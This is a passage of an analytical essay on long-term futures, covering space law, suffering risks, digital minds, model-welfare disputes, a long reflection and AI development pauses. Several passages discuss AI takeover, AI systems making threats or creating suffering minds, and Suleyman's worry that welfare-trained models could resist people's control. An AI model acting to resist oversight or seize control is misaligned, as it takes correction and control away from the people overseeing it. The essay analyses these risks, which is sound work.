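Space law in 2026 is not that clear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still its foundation, and forbids countries to claim any part of space as their territory, whether by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. The treaty leaves open whether a company may own what it mines there. A US law of 2015 allows American citizens to own what they mine, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Dozens of countries have signed the US-led Artemis Accords of 2020, which state that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the resources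 of the Moon and other bodies in the Solar System a common heritage of humanity, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

None of these agreements provides a way to divide up other stars. The 1967 treaty rules out national claims to them, but any country may withdraw on a year's notice, which would be a very short wait for a country about to send out the first interstellar probes.

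## Lasting suffering on a vast scale

A civilisation that spread through the galaxy would be a disaster if most of the lives in it were miserable. It would be worse than extinction, because extinction leaves an empty world, which is neither good nor bad in itself. The harm would grow with every star the civilisation settled and every century it lasted.

Writers on the subject call this danger a suffering risk, or s-risk. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor apply the term to any event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Such an event need not make the future worse than extinction. In their example, a future holds 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Many people would call that future very good despite its enormous amount of misery. A state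 is worse than extinction only if its suffering outweighs everything good in it, and people disagree about how much suffering that takes.

### How such a state could arise

Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts the possibilities by cause. Suffering may be a by-product of some other aim, somebody may inflict it deliberately, or it may occur in nature without anyone's involvement.

Factory farming is an example of suffering as a by-product. Farmers don't want their animals to suffer, but the cheapest ways of producing meat involve miserable conditions. The meat industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Baumann doesn't count even this as an s-risk, because he reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

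Sadism, hatred of another group or a wish for revenge could lead people to inflict suffering deliberately, and a cruel permanent ruler could do so for as long as the regime lasted. Parties who take no pleasure in suffering could also inflict it during a conflict. If one side cares about suffering and the other doesn't, the indifferent side can threaten to create a great deal of it unless it gets its way. Carrying out the threat would leave everyone worse off, so both sides have a reason to settle. Countries also have a reason to avoid war, but they still fight when they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. DiGiovanni expects the same causes of conflict to apply to advanced AI systems.

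Natural suffering is already common on Earth, where wild animals go hungry, fall ill and get eaten. Such suffering would be an s-risk if it occurred on a great many planets. Baumann finds this the least worrying possibility, since astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere. If people spread wildlife to other planets, he would count the resulting suffering as a by-product of settling space.

### Digital minds without protection

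By-product suffering could be far greater among digital minds than on farms, because owners could copy the minds almost without limit. If one in a million of the 10⁴⁵ digital lives that the Milky Way might hold were miserable, there would be 10³⁹ miserable lives, a thousand times the number of biological lives the galaxy could hold.

The owners of digital minds might use them in ways that make them suffer. Most obviously, they might make them work, much like slaves, whose owners mostly wanted their labour and gave little thought to their pain. Scientists might simulate whole worlds to study how societies or species develop, and a detailed enough simulation of evolution could contain generations of animals that really feel hunger and fear. Other people might torment simulated characters for entertainment. Pain might also be useful in training. Baumann notes that evolution relies on pain, which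 suggests that learning may be more efficient with both negative and positive rewards than with positive ones alone. Developers already use negative rewards, though a program need not feel anything when it receives one.

All this assumes that digital minds can suffer, which followers of Searle would deny.

Such a state would also have to last, and factory farming may not, because meat grown from cells could become cheaper than keeping animals. Digital suffering would end if engineers found that minds without pain worked just as well for the same money. It would persist only if painless designs always cost a little more and whoever was in charge was never willing to pay the difference. A ruler who disliked suffering even slightly might give up 0.1% of output to prevent it, but an indifferent one would give up nothing. Under uncontrolled competition, even a small extra cost might drive out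 the painless designs. The digital victims could do little to protect themselves, since their owners could delete, reset or redesign any that resisted.

### When failing to create happy people is no loss

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony, but far fewer think it wrong not to have a child who would be happy. Philosophers call the general form of this view the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, but creating a happy life is at best neutral. If that is right, extinction does some good by preventing miserable lives and no harm by preventing happy ones.

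Greaves and MacAskill discuss a wider family of person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. They reply, as they do for AI takeover, that people can still improve the lives of a large population that will exist anyway.

That reply fails on the narrowest person-affecting views, under which two outcomes can be compared only if they contain exactly the same people. A future that protected digital minds and one that exploited them would soon contain different individuals, so on a narrow view neither is better. Greaves and MacAskill consider such views implausible for this reason. On wider views, we pair each member of the smaller population with a member of the larger one and compare their welfare, so the protected population can count as better off.

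The table compares three futures, using invented amounts of happiness and suffering. For simplicity, the happiness and the suffering belong to different people, none of whom is alive today.

| Moral view | Extinction | Mostly happy future (1,000 happiness, 10 suffering) | Mostly miserable future (100 happiness, 1,000 suffering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | 0 | 990 | −900 |
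| Suffering counts 200 times as much | 0 | −1,000 | −199,900 |
| Creating happy lives is neutral | 0 | −10 | −1,000 |

The three views differ on whether the mostly happy future is better than extinction, but on all of them it is far better than the miserable one. People who disagree about extinction can therefore still agree on which kind of surviving civilisation to aim for.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

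Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for every future that survival makes possible, including the terrible ones. By a person's own values, preventing extinction is worthwhile only if they expect the future to contain more happiness per unit of suffering than they think is needed to make up for that suffering.

Some prominent effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor consider this ratio much too high and think nobody has enough evidence for one so extreme. They accept that expected happiness is greater than expected suffering, if extreme forms of each count equally. But most of that expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it, so they are less confident that a typical future would be good.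 If the true ratio is 100 to one, someone who thinks ten units of happiness make up for one of suffering should want civilisation to survive, while someone who requires 1,000 should not. On the strictest views, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering.

Althaus and Gloor recommend that people who hold such views cooperate closely with those working to prevent extinction, rather than oppose humanity's survival, because other people's values also deserve respect and both groups lose if they fight. They also accept that moral uncertainty is a reason to keep humanity alive, since survivors could keep thinking about these questions. But DiGiovanni points out that the futures with the most suffering tend to be those in which humane values have lost control, so people might reach better conclusions and be unable to act on them.

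Cooperation is harder when one project affects both dangers. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers suffering and extinction together partly because reducing one risk may increase another. Disaster shelters, for example, might save humanity from extinction, but Althaus and Gloor worry that the survivors would rebuild a society with worse values and more dangerous arms races than ours. Measures that make the world more stable look safer, since they probably reduce both risks.

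### Common-sense Infernotopia

Even someone who gives suffering no special priority can conclude that survival is bad in expectation. This argument comes from *Beyond Existential Risk*, in which MacAskill and Assadi describe Common-sense Infernotopia, a counterpart to their common-sense utopia. In this scenario, all the Solar System's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering.

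They then imagine a choice. A decision-maker can let Infernotopia happen, or use a technology that will either make it ten times as large or bring civilisation to a painless end before it begins. If ten times as many victims make it ten times as bad, and *p* is the chance of the painless end, the gamble has an expected badness of

(1 − *p*) × 10

compared with 1 for doing nothing. The gamble is therefore worth taking only if *p* is above 90%. The paper prints the condition as *p* below 0.1, which appears to be a slip, since it is the chance of the larger hell that has to be below 10%.

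MacAskill and Assadi find it at least fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. They add that a hell could always become twice as bad by growing much bigger, so there is no limit to how bad it could get. But a wonderful society that became ten times as large would not seem to them anything like ten times as good, which suggests that there may be a limit to how good a society can get.

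Trouble follows if both intuitions are right. Let the best possible future score 1, and let a hell that fills one star system score −1. By MacAskill and Assadi's count, there are about 10²² star systems within reach, so a hell that filled them all would score −10²². If *q* is the chance of that hell, and every other future in which civilisation survives is as good as possible, then

expected value of survival = (1 − *q*) − *q* × 10²²

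This is negative if *q* exceeds about one in 10²². With a chance of one in a billion billion, the result is about −10,000. Nobody could justify confidence that the true chance is smaller than that. MacAskill and Assadi use this conclusion, which they don't endorse, to argue against the idea that an upper limit on value would justify concentrating on existential catastrophe.

#### What a critic can reply

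A critic could deny that goodness has an upper limit. Utopias that filled 10²² star systems would then be as good as the corresponding hells were bad, and survival would be worthwhile as long as the utopias were more likely. But the critic would also have to accept that some future could be so good that a 0.1% chance of reaching it would justify risking the common-sense utopia.

Badness might instead have its own limit. If the worst possible future were 1,000 times as bad as the best is good, survival would be bad in expectation only if the chance of that future were above about 0.1%. Comparing two hells of different sizes can't rule out a limit, because badness could grow steadily over every size anyone can picture and still level off eventually. But it is hard to believe that, near the limit, adding a trillion victims would make almost no difference. The critic could also question the intuitions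 themselves. If people can't really imagine ten times as many tortured beings, they probably can't imagine ten times as many happy ones either.

The argument also relies on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. Anyone who rejects it for that reason must also disregard the chances of enormous happy populations that make preventing extinction look so valuable.

A more technical reply relies on the beings whose lives we can't affect, such as past animals and distant aliens. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that when this background population is large enough, many theories that don't treat value as a simple sum behave as if they did. Average utilitarianism, which judges a world by its average welfare, is the simplest case. Suppose 10¹⁸ beings have an average welfare of 1. Adding ten billion with a welfare of 3 raises the average by about 0.00000002,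 and adding ten times as many raises it by almost exactly ten times as much. Adding ten billion with a welfare of −1 lowers it by the same amount that adding ten billion with a welfare of 3 raises it.

MacAskill and Assadi think theories with an upper limit on value would behave similarly. Human civilisation could add only a little to the good in a very large universe, and over such a small range value would rise almost in proportion to the good added. That would reduce the imbalance between heaven and hell, though they expect losses would still count for much more than gains under such theories. The reply also depends on how many beings exist elsewhere, which nobody knows.

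### How likely it is

80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but says it is hard to know because so few people have studied them. It thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing them. Suppose a state worse than extinction were a thousand times less likely than extinction. Halving its probability would then be worth as much as halving the probability of extinction only if the state were a thousand times as bad. Some moral views imply that it would be, while others imply that it would be far less bad than that.

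The main reason for optimism is that hardly anybody wants suffering for its own sake. Most people want less of it, and most goals an AI system might have don't involve it.

But indifference might be enough to cause suffering on this scale. Althaus and Gloor argue that a powerful AI system with no concern for suffering would create minds that suffer if doing so helped its goals even slightly. The system would need only one use for such minds, and there are many possible uses. If ten possible uses were independent and each had a 1% chance of arising, the chance of at least one arising would be 9.6%. The 1% figure is a guess, however, and the possibilities may not be independent, since all ten depend on whether digital minds can suffer.

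Althaus and Gloor also admit that an indifferent system might create happy minds by accident. They expect accidental suffering to be more common, because more arrangements of matter produce something terrible than something people would value. Counting possible arrangements can mislead, though. In a different context, MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. That comparison is more reassuring when someone is trying to produce happiness than when a system is indifferent to it.

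Solving the alignment problem would remove some of these dangers but could add others. An aligned system might carry out a cruel owner's wishes, or spread life without doing much about the suffering in it. DiGiovanni also describes a "near miss", in which training almost succeeds. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no goal concerning suffering, but a system trained to reduce suffering might, through a small error, end up with the goal of increasing it. OpenAI once had a harmless accident of this kind, when a bug trained a language model to produce as much text that people rated badly as possible, instead of avoiding it. So a system with nearly human values, which seemed a milder result in the case of AI takeover, could in rare cases be the worst result.

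Preventing the worst outcomes may still be easier than achieving the best ones. Althaus and Gloor compare creating a utopia to hitting a bull's-eye, whereas avoiding hell only requires missing one part of the board. For example, researchers could study how to keep AI systems from making and carrying out threats, without solving all of alignment. DiGiovanni considers such work more reliably useful against s-risks than general alignment research. But if many unrelated causes could produce vast suffering, blocking one of them would achieve little.

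### What early rules could change

MacAskill and Assadi include the legal rights of digital beings among the decisions that could become permanent once AGI can enforce laws indefinitely. Protections would be easier to pass before the economy depended on the practices they banned. For example, a ban on painful training methods would cause little economic disruption while few AI systems could plausibly suffer, but far more once trillions of them did most of the world's work.

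Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. The law could still protect digital minds, just as cruelty laws protect animals, which aren't legal persons either. It could restrict how people design and treat digital minds without letting them vote or own property. If digital minds had those rights, their owners could make copies of them to gain power.

Lawmakers who wrongly decided that digital minds couldn't suffer might permit misery on an enormous scale, while those who made the opposite mistake might sacrifice human interests for machines that felt nothing. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major laws on digital rights should expire unless renewed, so that legislators can use later evidence to correct their first attempt. DiGiovanni favours spreading a general norm against actions that risk immense suffering, which people could adopt without first agreeing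 on a theory of consciousness.

### The 2026 dispute over model welfare

AI companies have started to make such choices about their own products. In 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in rare, extreme cases (Jackson, 2025, *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*). In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company writes that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally, but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution".

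On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported the company as saying that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Users may still express ordinary frustration, explore dark themes in fiction and test the models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported a backlash, with arguments over users' control and whether anyone should treat software like a person.

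Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had attacked Anthropic's approach three weeks before the ban. Suleyman (2026) wrote in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AI systems "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that people must not train them to act as though they do. He thinks Anthropic is in effect using its constitution to teach Claude that it may be conscious and that people may owe it a duty of care. He expects a system trained this way to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and his main concern is that controlling it "may well be impossible". He wants public debate and shared norms about what developers put in their training documents.

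He repeated the objection in a podcast interview, which TechSpot covered in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he said that Microsoft would not adopt similar measures and that he would oppose them as long as he held his job.

Suleyman's argument about control doesn't depend on his claim about consciousness. A system that felt nothing could still learn to resist people who ignored its supposed rights, and that would make AI takeover more likely. But the argument applies much more to what developers teach their models than to rules about how users behave. A company could forbid cruelty, or avoid training methods that might cause pain, without teaching its models that they deserve anything.

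Asking the models whether they can suffer would not settle the question. A model trained to deny having feelings, or to express uncertainty about them, will do so whether or not it has them. If companies adopt either practice before researchers find a better test, their models' statements will be of little use in deciding what protection digital minds need.

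## A stable society that keeps its choices open

A society that doesn't know whether digital minds can suffer has good reason not to permanently fix how they are treated. The same applies to deciding who owns the stars, and to most other decisions that could become permanent. Several of the philosophers who worry about these decisions therefore want civilisation to reach a different kind of lasting state, in which it is safe from catastrophe but can still change its values and institutions.

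### Safety first, then reflection

Ord sets out a plan of this kind in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Next would come the long reflection, a period for working out what sort of future would be best. Only then would humanity try to bring that future about. MacAskill also promoted the idea, and suggested in 2018 that ten billion people might spend 10,000 years on the reflection, according to Torges (2026) in *How long is the long reflection?*

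Security has to come first because nobody could reflect for that long at today's level of danger. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. If every century carried that risk, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 10,000 years would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million.

A slow decline in risk would not be enough either. MacAskill gives the general condition in a footnote to *Better Futures*. If *h*(*t*) is the yearly risk of leaving some state at time *t*, the chance of never leaving it is

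e^(−∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

This is above zero only if the risks of all future years add up to a finite total, so *h*(*t*) must fall faster than 1/*t*. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year a century from now. If it falls in proportion to 1/*t* after that, civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting from then until year 10,000, and the chance keeps shrinking towards zero. If it falls in proportion to 1/*t*², there is a 37% chance that catastrophe never happens.

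### A good place to stop on the way

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stage at which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one version of it. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can see that higher ground would help. For a society, higher ground might mean wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe, because these are useful whatever people later decide to aim for. It would also mean debates that better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that nobody could easily overturn the arrangement.

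He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have done badly since Plato, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. The second approach is safer but helps little when AI raises many enormous problems at once. Governments might have to choose, for instance, between hurrying to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser first.

The idea is still vague, and MacAskill calls his list provisional. People who disagree about the best future may also disagree about which societies are on track for it. For example, someone who thinks only religious devotion matters could believe that centuries of open debate would lead society away from the best future.

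### Institutions that change only by approved routes

Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for such a society to build institutions that are stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, AI systems might defend a constitution against coups, invasions and drift in their own values, yet accept any amendment that voters passed by the proper procedure. That procedure might then last for millions of years, even if the laws changed every decade.

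But voters might use the procedure to abolish it. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by a two-thirds majority to let Hitler's government make laws without it, after police had arrested many Communist deputies and while stormtroopers threatened the remaining deputies. In response, West Germany's 1949 constitution prohibited any amendment of some principles, including human dignity and democracy.

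An AI-enforced constitution would present the same choice. If voters could change any part of it, one bad vote could permanently end their freedom to choose. If the chance of such a vote were one in a thousand each year, the open society would last about 1,000 years on average, well short of the 7,400 years required in Tarsney's pessimistic space-settling case. Making some rules unamendable would help the society last longer, but would also lock in its founders' opinion of which rules those should be.

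It can also be hard to tell whether a society has kept its choices open. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition of lock-in, which depends on how predictable the future has become, doesn't distinguish a rash decision to make today's best guess permanent from the settled views of a thoughtful society. After thousands of years of reflection, people might be very unlikely to change their minds but still free to do so, which most supporters of the long reflection would call a success.

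### A treaty that runs out

MacAskill and Assadi propose renewal clauses in their essay for Forethought. For example, ten countries that control nearly all the world's computing power might sign a treaty in 2030 that lists which AI systems count as possibly conscious, bans training methods that might hurt those systems, and appoints inspectors to enforce the ban. The treaty would expire in 2050 unless all ten renewed it.

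Suppose that by 2045 researchers have a reliable test for consciousness and find that the list covers the wrong systems. If the treaty were permanent and could be amended only by unanimous consent, a single country whose industry profited from the mistake could block a correction. If each of the ten countries independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of correcting the list would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With the renewal clause, the mistaken list lapses in 2050 unless every country votes to keep it.

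The clause puts a good treaty at just as much risk. If the list was right, and each country again has a 95% chance of voting to renew, the treaty has a 60% chance of surviving 2050. Requiring only seven votes out of ten would raise either figure to about 99.9%, but the outvoted countries might leave.

Expiry also can't undo what people did while the treaty was in force. If the treaty had given digital minds the vote, their owners could have made billions of copies by 2050, and the copies would help elect the governments that decided on renewal. If a ban on interstellar probes lapsed for just one year, people could launch probes that nobody could call back. Expiry therefore suits clauses that grant powers, such as the inspectors' powers, while a ban on irreversible acts is safer if it stays in force until countries agree to lift it.

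Several parties could defeat the treaty. A country outside it might build its own data centres and ignore it, or a signatory might secretly prepare for the day it expired. The hardest case is a signatory so far ahead of the others by 2050 that it no longer needs them. It might have obeyed a permanent treaty enforced by AI systems it couldn't override, but a renewal date lets it lawfully leave or demand better terms.

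### The same machinery could close the choices

The inspectors in this example would need access to every large data centre and a way to shut one down. Finnveden and colleagues warn that keeping an institution open to approved change might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values. AI police that reliably protect elections could protect a dictator just as reliably if somebody changed their instructions, and so could surveillance meant to stop bioweapon attacks.

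The risk that somebody captures the enforcement system for good grows with the length of the reflection. If the risk is 0.1% each year, it is 1% over a decade, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A system that would be acceptable for a short reflection could be disastrous for a 10,000-year one, unless people kept making it harder to capture.

Doing without enforcement would be risky too. A world that can't stop would-be permanent rulers stays open only until one of them succeeds, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming locked in. So the enforcement system has to be less likely to be captured than an unprotected world is to fall under permanent rule. A body that could block only a short list of irreversible acts, used AI systems from several suppliers and had no role in elections or policing would be of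 little use to someone trying to seize power, though its controllers might still ask for more powers in every emergency.

It may also be hard to tell early on which kind of future a society is heading for. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that makes society steadily more stable while it reflects on what it wants. This looks like existential security followed by a long reflection if all of humanity takes part, but it could lead to permanent rule by a small group if only that group does. The institutions might be much the same in both cases for the first few decades.

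### Would reflection improve anything?

By 2026 some people thought the long reflection could be much shorter. If AI could compress a century of intellectual progress into a decade, it might compress reflection too. Torges has the impression that thinkers in the field take seriously a period of weeks or months. He objects that reflection combines learning, which means reaching more accurate beliefs, with what he calls becoming, the process by which a person comes to value different things. He argues that AI can greatly speed up learning but not becoming.

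In one of Torges's examples, an AI system simulates a person's future thinking and reports that, with more reflection, they would want to maximise a particular crystalline structure. The person doesn't want that now, and hearing the report won't make them want it. They would have to go through the experiences that led there, which would take time on the scale of a human life. Different ways of reflecting could also lead the same person to different values, and he thinks there is no special reason to treat any one of them as the right one.

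If that is correct, whoever defines what counts as approved reflection partly decides its result. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a handful of AI companies were already deciding how much discretion AI systems have, and that he expects the systems' character to affect how people begin to reflect on big decisions. A society that relied on a few companies' chatbots to help it reflect might therefore have fewer choices open to it than it seemed to have.

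Free and informed people may never converge on the same values, as discussed earlier, but the case for waiting doesn't require them to. It requires only that a later decision would probably be better than one made now, by enough to cover the risk of waiting. Let *v*₀ be the value of deciding now, *v*₁ the value of deciding later, and *r* the chance that a catastrophe or a seizure of power makes the future worthless in the meantime. Waiting is better if

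(1 − *r*) × *v*₁ > *v*₀

If *r* is 5%, the later decision has to be about 5% better. If *r* is 20%, it has to be 25% better.

MacAskill and Assadi distinguish changing when lock-in happens from improving what people lock in. Agreements to slow AGI development, or a temporary ban on claiming space, would delay lock-in. Sharing power more widely within the institutions that govern AGI would improve the result even if the date stayed the same. A government could put off a decision for fifty years without learning anything, or greatly improve one due next month by consulting people it had left out. MacAskill and Assadi also allow for bringing a decision forward, which would make sense if today's decision-makers were better than their likely successors.

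### The cost of waiting

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths.

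On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future lives, a total utilitarian would accept six million deaths from delayed medicine if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 17 million. People who give extra weight to those now alive would demand a much larger reduction. Much of the long reflection need not delay medicine, since a society can cure cancer without claiming other star systems. Slowing AI development does delay it, but Amodei still concluded that companies must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

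### How much time one company can buy

MacAskill thinks a long reflection could grow out of a short one. In one scenario from Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, the country that leads in AI pauses frontier development for a month, then extends the pause if its leaders find they need more time. In another, it invites every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for a world with AGI, and the delegates adopt a temporary one that lasts a year. This resembles lock-in escape velocity, in which a ruler turns ten years in power into permanent rule, but with a benign result. Each extension would draw on newer evidence and better AI advice. But after a month, the people in charge might also decide that they don't need to reflect any further.

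Competition also makes it hard for an AI company to slow down, because it may fall behind its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described in July 2026. Anthropic had said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. One of those critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

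In November 2026 Anthropic did slow down by itself. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

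Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At that rate, gaining a month would take a delay of more than a year, although a delay that long would probably also slow research more.

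Other measures look more effective in the same modelling. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects that if it did this throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. That would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

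These figures measure only the change in timing. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal or more reliably aligned, the delay could matter far more than the three days alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point to Fortune (2026), calling slowdowns earlier in the year a good first step. He wanted predictable and verifiable pacing at all the leading companies, and said they still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

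A whole country could wait longer than one company. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless China paused too, the United States could therefore renew MacAskill's one-month pause about a dozen times at most before it lost its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he supports talks with China on safety. If Lifland is right about how long reducing the risk would take, no country now has a long enough lead to reach existential security alone.

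## How the candidates compare with one another and with extinction

The table compares the seven candidates and extinction on Tarsney's four tests. The last test, complement persistence, is how long a world that did not enter the state would stay out of it. All the judgements are rough.

| Candidate | Importance | Tractability | Persistence | Complement persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Probably high. Nobody would have chosen the goals that shaped the future. | Moderate. Alignment research and slower development may lower the risk. | High. AI systems can copy themselves and check for drift. | Uncertain. More capable systems renew the danger until researchers solve alignment. |
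| Permanent rule | Very variable. A cruel ruler could be worse than extinction, and a wise one better than many free societies. | Moderate. Audits and shared control of AI could help, and few people work on them. | High once loyal AI replaces soldiers and officials. | Uncertain. Free societies would keep facing would-be rulers. |
| Uncontrolled competition | High if it eliminates consciousness, lower if it favours contented minds. | Low. If competition drives history, deliberate efforts may achieve little. | Moderate. New technology could still upset the result. | Low to moderate. Treaties must hold for as long as there are rivals. |
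| Fixed moral values | High if the values exclude most future beings. | Low to moderate. Old disputes are crowded, but few people have firm views on digital minds. | High once people can choose their successors' values. | Moderate. An open debate could still close later. |
| Staying on Earth, or a bad division of space | Enormous for a total utilitarian, modest for someone who thinks a happy Earth is nearly ideal. | Moderate. Nobody owns the stars yet, and the law on them is thin. | Low for a choice to stay, high for ownership of stars that are easy to defend. | High. Nobody can call back ships that have left. |
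| Vast suffering | Very high. People who disagree about extinction can agree that this is worse. | Uncertain. Blocking one cause may leave many others. | Moderate. It ends if painless designs become as cheap as painful ones. | Uncertain. Later governments could repeal early protections. |
| Stable open society | High if later decisions would be much better than today's. | Low to moderate. It needs cooperation between rivals. | Low unless the yearly risk of catastrophe or capture falls quickly. | High if the alternative is a state that nobody can leave. |
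| Extinction | High if future lives are good on the whole. | Moderate. Preparing for pandemics and tracking asteroids lower the risk. | High. No other species may build a civilisation for hundreds of millions of years. | Uncertain. Survivors may face the same risk again. |

No candidate does well on every test, and neither does extinction. The test in the last column is the hardest to pass, because most of these dangers could return after people had avoided them once.

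### Overlaps and trade-offs

The rows describe overlapping possibilities, so we can't add up their probabilities. A permanent ruler would probably also fix society's values, decide who owned the stars and choose how to treat digital minds. If permanent rule had a 5% chance, fixed values a 6% chance, and the two together a 4% chance, the chance of at least one would be 7%. Vast suffering overlaps with almost every other row, because takeover, a cruel ruler, ruthless competition and narrow moral values could all lead to it.

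Preventing one state can also make another more likely. Aligned AI is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a person who wants to seize it. A world government could end uncontrolled competition, as Assadi points out, but it could become a permanent tyranny. Settling space makes one disaster less likely to kill everyone, but it begins dividing up the stars and makes more suffering possible.

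Suppose a central authority over AI would lower the chance of takeover by two percentage points and raise the chance of permanent tyranny by one. If a free future scores 100 and an AI-led one 10, preventing takeover adds 1.8 points to the expected score. If tyranny scores 0, the added risk of it subtracts one point, and the authority is worthwhile. If tyranny scores below −80, the added risk subtracts more than 1.8 points, and the authority does more harm than good even though it makes takeover less likely.

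### Is extinction special?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. For someone who counts only the present generation, the larger difference is between the first two. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains that Parfit thought the difference between the last two was larger, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing.

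Extinction seems special because its persistence needs so little explanation. An extinct species stays extinct without any effort, whereas a dictatorship has to guard against rebels, drift and invaders for millions of years. Greaves and Tarsney find that attempts to improve values and institutions lack such a clear mechanism for persistence.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would build a technological civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. If that didn't happen, there would still be the roughly 50% chance, mentioned earlier, that aliens would settle the region. Taking both chances as exactly 50%, the region stays empty with a probability of only

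0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If the replacements would be as good as us on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

How much a replacement civilisation matters depends on which future we are counting. A 50% chance of a new civilisation over 500 million years is a yearly rate of about 1.4 in a billion. Over the million years used in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, the chance of a replacement would be about 0.14%, which would barely change the estimate. But 500 million years is short compared with the ten trillion years a galactic civilisation could last, so replacement matters most in the futures that produce the largest estimates.

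The quality of the replacements matters too. If a human-led civilisation is worth 1 and a replacement is worth *R*, preventing extinction gains

1 − 0.75 × *R*

When *R* is 0.5, the result is 0.625. When *R* is above about 1.33, the result is negative, meaning extinction would improve the future. Expecting other civilisations to be worse than ours is a judgement about quality, which people who focus on extinction often hope to avoid. Both 50% figures are guesses, and a technological species has evolved on Earth only once.

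Even a 75% reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in the other numbers, and would not by itself put malaria nets ahead. The reduction matters more when comparing extinction with the other candidates, because they may be within a factor of four of extinction.

### If nothing else lasts

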